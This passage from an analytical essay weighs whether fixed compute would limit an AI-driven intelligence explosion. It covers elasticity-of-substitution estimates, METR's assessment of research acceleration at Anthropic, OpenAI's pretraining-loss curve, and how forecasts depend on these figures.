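Davidson's strongest reply is that compute matters only because researchers use it to run experiments, and better software reduces the compute each experiment needs. If a new method halves the compute needed to train a model of a given ability, a company can train twice as many such models on the same chips. The supply of experiments would therefore grow along with the supply of labour during an explosion, and the formula would no longer have a fixed input.

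A sceptic can answer that small experiments don't show what will happen at full scale, so researchers need experiments close in size to the largest models, and better software doesn't let a company run more of these. If the software makes both the experiments and the largest model twice as efficient, the company can still run only the same number of experiments at, say, 1% of the largest model's size.

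Davidson responds that over the previous ten years, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of near-frontier experiments anyone could run fell considerably. If those experiments had been the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed down, and he sees no sign that it did. This is a good point, but the growth in research staff could have hidden a slowdown. His argument also depends on how much algorithmic progress there was. The experiments with older and newer language networks suggest that most of the measured gain came from methods that help more as training runs get larger. If so, steady measured gains do not show that researchers kept finding new methods at the same rate.

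### How AI companies divide their budgets

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from data on AI companies. Compute has become far cheaper relative to researchers' wages. A company that can easily use experiments in place of researchers should respond by buying much more compute per employee, while one that needs the two in fixed proportions should hardly change the mix. In their model, each halving of the price of compute relative to wages multiplies compute per employee by 2^σ.

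The data consist of 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The estimated σ was 2.58, meaning that each halving in the price of compute led to about six times as much compute per employee. On this estimate, labour and compute replace each other easily, and fixed compute puts no ceiling on research output.

They then repeated the calculation with near-frontier experiments as the input instead of raw compute, and estimated σ at −0.10. The theory doesn't allow a negative σ, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

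The results diverge because the price of compute fell while the price of experiments rose. Training runs grew so fast that, even with much cheaper computation, the price of an experiment of a given size relative to those runs rose faster than wages. Over the same years, the companies devoted a growing share of their spending to compute. Measured by the price of compute, they seem to have bought more because it got cheaper, which suggests that compute and researchers are substitutes. Measured by the price of experiments, they seem to have spent more because they couldn't do without them, which suggests that the two are complements.

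Neither estimate is strong evidence. Whitfill and Wu estimated many wages from job advertisements and salary websites, and their staff figures include people who do no research. For research compute, they relied on one report that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024, and they applied this ratio to every company in every year. This assumption especially weakens the second estimate. If research compute is always a third of training compute, the number of near-frontier experiments never changes. The estimate of σ then depends only on how staff numbers varied with prices at a given scale of training, with no independent information about research compute. Whitfill and Wu warn that it could be badly wrong.

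Their theory is more useful than their estimates, because it shows what an explosion requires. Let A be the efficiency of software and F the effective research effort, which combines labour and compute through the CES formula. Software improves at the rate

dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F^λ

where θ is a constant, φ measures whether ideas get easier or harder to find as software improves, and λ, at most 1, allows for the waste when many researchers work in parallel. AI labour grows in proportion to A, since more efficient software runs more AI researchers on the same chips. The condition for explosive growth then depends on σ:

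| σ | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|
| Below 1 | φ > 1 |
| Equal to 1 | φ + (labour's weight × λ) > 1 |
| Above 1 | φ + λ > 1 |

If σ is below 1, research effort has a ceiling, so an explosion requires φ above 1. But if φ were above 1, human researchers alone could have set off an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible. If σ is above 1, the condition for an explosion is much easier to meet.

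In the same equation, both inputs to F grow in proportion to A if more efficient software also multiplies the number of useful experiments. Neither input becomes scarce relative to the other, so φ + λ > 1 is enough whatever σ is. If only near-frontier experiments are useful, their number stays fixed and the stricter condition applies when σ is below 1. Much of the dispute about σ is therefore about how small an experiment can be and still teach researchers something about the largest models.

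### Whether ideas run out

Even without a compute bottleneck, an explosion can fail if ideas get harder to find too quickly. Forecasters often summarise this in a number r, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs. If r is above 1, doubling the inputs more than doubles the efficiency of software. When the researchers are software, this gives the next round more than twice the labour, and growth accelerates. If r is below 1, each round adds less than the last. According to Whitfill and Wu, a 2024 study by Ege Erdil and colleagues estimated these returns and found that they might be high enough for an explosion, but the evidence was mixed.

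Methods that pay off only at large scale can distort r, because compute would stay roughly constant in a software explosion. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, uses invented numbers to show by how much:

1. In 2025 a company trains its best model with 10²⁵ FLOP, and in 2026 it trains a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.
2. Matching the 2026 model with the 2025 methods would have taken 10²⁶ FLOP, so the new methods appear to be about 3.3 times as efficient.
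3. If the company had used the new methods with only 10²⁵ FLOP, the old methods might have matched the result with 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The gain at fixed compute is therefore 2.5.

Davidson concludes that the distortion is small because he guesses that companies measure their progress every few months, which leaves training compute little time to grow between measurements. Over the full year in his example, however, the distortion lowers the growth rate of efficiency, and so r, by about a quarter. That would reduce an r of 1.2, at which progress accelerates, to 0.9, at which it slows down. He asks AI companies to publish the comparison at fixed compute, which would settle this question with little effort.

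### Slow tasks within research

Besides compute, tasks that AI hardly speeds up could hold back research done by AI. By Amdahl's law, these tasks limit the gain from speeding up all the others. The economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti built a 2026 model of economic growth around such weak links. In their model, goods and ideas both come from many tasks that substitute poorly for one another. Growth accelerates as machines take over more tasks, but only slowly, because the tasks left to people limit the gain from automating the rest.

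AI's abilities were uneven in autumn 2026, according to OpenAI's records. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers tasks that researchers gave to the company's agents, which are AI systems that work through a job by themselves. In October, the agents completed an estimated 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs. But Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that they failed 75% of the time at writing inference code, the software that runs finished models for users.

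In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models produced the ratings, and they could well overrate work like their own.

These figures describe how much research labour AI supplies (L in the formula). They give no information about σ between labour and compute, since a company could automate every research task and still have to wait for experiments. They do show that labour was far from unlimited in 2026 and that AI labour uses compute. Udinmwen reports that some researchers' agents cost up to $23,000 a day, and a chip running an agent can't be used for an experiment at the same time. If its stock of chips were truly fixed, a company could get more AI labour only by running fewer experiments, serving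 fewer customers or making its software more efficient.

The evidence is better on whether coding and the rest of research are weak links for each other. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that each engineer was contributing eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, worked out what this implies about σ between coding and other research work.

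Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI speeds up only that half. If coding and other work had to stay in fixed proportion (σ = 0), infinitely fast coding would free half the day for the other work. That would double the other work, so the company would need only twice as much code. An eightfold increase would be impossible. For slightly higher values of σ it becomes possible but strange:

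| σ between coding and other work | Speed-up in coding needed for 8 times the code | Share of time left for coding |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 times | 3.5% |
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% |

Kwa thinks it's reasonable to believe that the speed-up was less than 23-fold and that Anthropic's staff still spent more than 17% of their time on code, so σ is at least 0.5. Each researcher's output rises by a factor of 2.3 to 2.9 across the plausible range, with a central estimate of 2.5.

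Lines of code are a poor measure of useful work. Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, and AI tends to write longer programs for the same purpose. Kwa's rough correction for this lowers the increase to 4.4-fold, which is still more than fixed proportions allow. For the eightfold increase to shrink to twofold, three quarters of the code would have to be padding or tools that nobody needed. METR (2026) also warns that code production is hard to convert into research productivity. Still, coding and other research don't seem to be such strict complements that the slower one stops overall progress.

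Kwa converts researchers' productivity into the pace of research with a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. With compute fixed, researchers who are 2.83 times as productive speed up progress by a factor of 1.77, and doubling the pace takes researchers who are about 3.5 times as productive. But this formula is the Cobb–Douglas case, which assumes that σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, is 1, and the value of σ is in dispute.

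### Anthropic's doubled pace

A direct measurement of σ would compare how much AI has increased research labour with how much research has sped up. The closest to this is a METR team's eleven-week examination of Anthropic between August and October 2026, summarised in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). The team studied internal test results, training compute, staffing and surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain this. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI, though it thought other causes had mattered more in late 2025.

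Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, calculated how much labour this would require. The steps in Cotra (2026), *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, are roughly these:

1. A model's abilities depend on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software. If both used to contribute equally to growth and compute grows as before, doubling the overall pace means that software has to improve three times as fast. If compute contributed only a third, software has to improve 2.5 times as fast.
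2. If labour and compute for experiments matter equally and σ is 1, the increase in labour has to be the square of the increase in speed. Cotra takes a range of two to three times the speed, which needs four to nine times the labour.
3. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas faster, so by now the increase in labour may have to be around tenfold.

Anthropic's staff informally reported that AI made them about 12 times as productive, which Cotra finds a surprisingly good match. But the match depends on assuming σ is 1, and other values fit about as well. The table uses the CES formula to calculate how much labour is needed for software to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast on fixed compute, before accounting for ideas getting harder to find.

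| ρ | σ | Labour needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 6 to 9 times |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 8 to 12 times |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 11 to 22 times |
| −1 | 0.5 | no amount is enough |

Twelve times the labour is compatible with the top three rows, which include both Epoch AI's factory figure, where research is capped at about six times today's speed, and the case with no cap. The measurement counts only against the bottom row, where research can never exceed twice today's speed.

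Even that exclusion holds only if the doubling is real. Lorica notes that the estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the test results, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. At 1.4, software would have to improve at most 1.8 times as fast, and nine times the labour would achieve this even at ρ = −1. The staff's figure of 12 is no more certain, since software developers in an earlier METR trial believed that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the rest.

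Another objection is that AIs doing research may have contributed little to the acceleration. The blogger nostalgebraist, in a November 2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, points out that the rate of improvement of OpenAI's models also roughly doubled in 2024. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration in the best models overall to April 2024, and links it to reasoning models and the growing use of reinforcement learning. Coding agents were too weak then to explain it. Anthropic's rate of improvement did not double until late 2025. Anthropic may therefore have adopted the same kind of training later, in which case each company's pace doubled once, and the field's pace did not double twice.

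METR partly agrees with this, since it thinks other causes were more important in late 2025. The disagreement is over what has kept the pace high since then, and METR's reasons for crediting AI are redacted. If nostalgebraist is right, we can't infer anything about σ from the acceleration, because extra AI labour didn't cause it.

The METR team also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives this as one of the study's central conclusions and sees little sign of diminishing returns. But under nearly every row of the CES table, no bottleneck would be visible yet at ten times the labour. Even at σ = 0.71, that much labour makes research 2.4 times as fast, which is still well below its ceiling. The company's compute was also growing, so nobody has yet observed what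 happens when labour multiplies and compute stays fixed.

### The sudden fall in pretraining loss

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist released the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. Pachocki proposed that developers use this loss as a shared measure of progress for safety purposes.

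*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the losses of 13 models on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the probability that a model assigned to each correct piece of text rose by about 2% a year in the earlier period and 17% in the later one. Standard scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown.

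*gw's Shortform* (2026), by the LessWrong user gw, offers an ordinary explanation for the change that doesn't depend on AI researchers, though their share of the work was rising at the time. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described the model it trained around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The company could have fixed its pretraining problems, applied the ideas its human researchers had accumulated, and then used compute that had been available all along. Five or six months passed between that model and GPT-6.2, which is long enough for a very large training run, since outsiders usually estimate that one takes three or four months. gw doesn't claim to be certain of this explanation, but treats it as the default until someone offers a better one.

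On that account, compute and human ideas together caused the drop once a technical obstacle was removed. The drop would then resemble the jumps in the random model of technology, where costs stay flat until someone improves the slowest component. It would not show how well AI labour replaces compute. To test σ with the record, one would need to know how much compute went into each model and the experiments behind it, and how much of the research AI did.

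The size of the jump is also uncertain. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) mentions a concern that the figures may not correct for a change in how OpenAI's models divide text into tokens. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits the test sample is small.

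Pretraining loss also leaves out a large part of progress. Mowshowitz observes that it hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the later model was far more capable. OpenAI had made most of its progress in later stages of training, especially in teaching models to reason. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which published Anthropic's own loss curve in reply, also stresses that the measure does not depend on reinforcement learning. Anyone looking only at loss at the end of 2025 would have concluded that AI was stagnating.

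In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimates that among reasoning models anyone can download, abilities at a fixed loss still improved about 52% as fast as those of the best such models, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. If that also holds for the leading companies, a hard limit on pretraining would at most halve the pace of progress. Developers could continue to make up for the limit in later stages, so pretraining would be a soft bottleneck for AI as a whole.

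### Forecasts that depend on the answer

Forecasters have drawn very different conclusions from the evidence of 2026. Cotra's naive extrapolation, in which the acceleration keeps compounding, implies superintelligence within a year. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the "AI 2027" scenario, shortened its forecasts in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026. The update's forecasters all now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers or governments deliberately slow progress. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up one company's research. In a debate that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published the same month, Erdil gave only about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040.

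According to Kwa, the AI Futures Project assumes something close to the Cobb–Douglas function for labour and compute, so its model has no hard compute bottleneck. With ten times today's labour, research goes 3.2 times as fast under that assumption and 2.4 times as fast with Epoch AI's figure for σ, a difference too small to move a date in 2027 very far. With a thousand times the labour, the speeds are 32 and 4.9. So σ matters less for when AI can replace human researchers than for what happens in the year after. Someone could accept the short forecast for replacing researchers and still expect the intelligence explosion not to last.

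Even if the two sides agreed about σ, their forecasts could differ by a decade. A long forecast like Erdil's doesn't require a compute bottleneck, because AI could take many years to master the research tasks it now fails at, and full automation also includes physical work.

The argument for an explosion and the objection to it both assume that compute is fixed, but Kwa notes that it is currently tripling every year. In the CES formula, the ceiling on research speed rises in proportion to compute, so three years of such growth would raise the ceiling from 6 times today's speed to about 150 times, although much of that gain would be needed to offset ideas getting harder to find. Even with a hard compute bottleneck, AI research would continue at a pace tied to growth in chips, memory and power. If shortages of these are worst in the years before 2030, the ceiling would rise most slowly at about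 the time the AI Futures Project expects research labour to become abundant.
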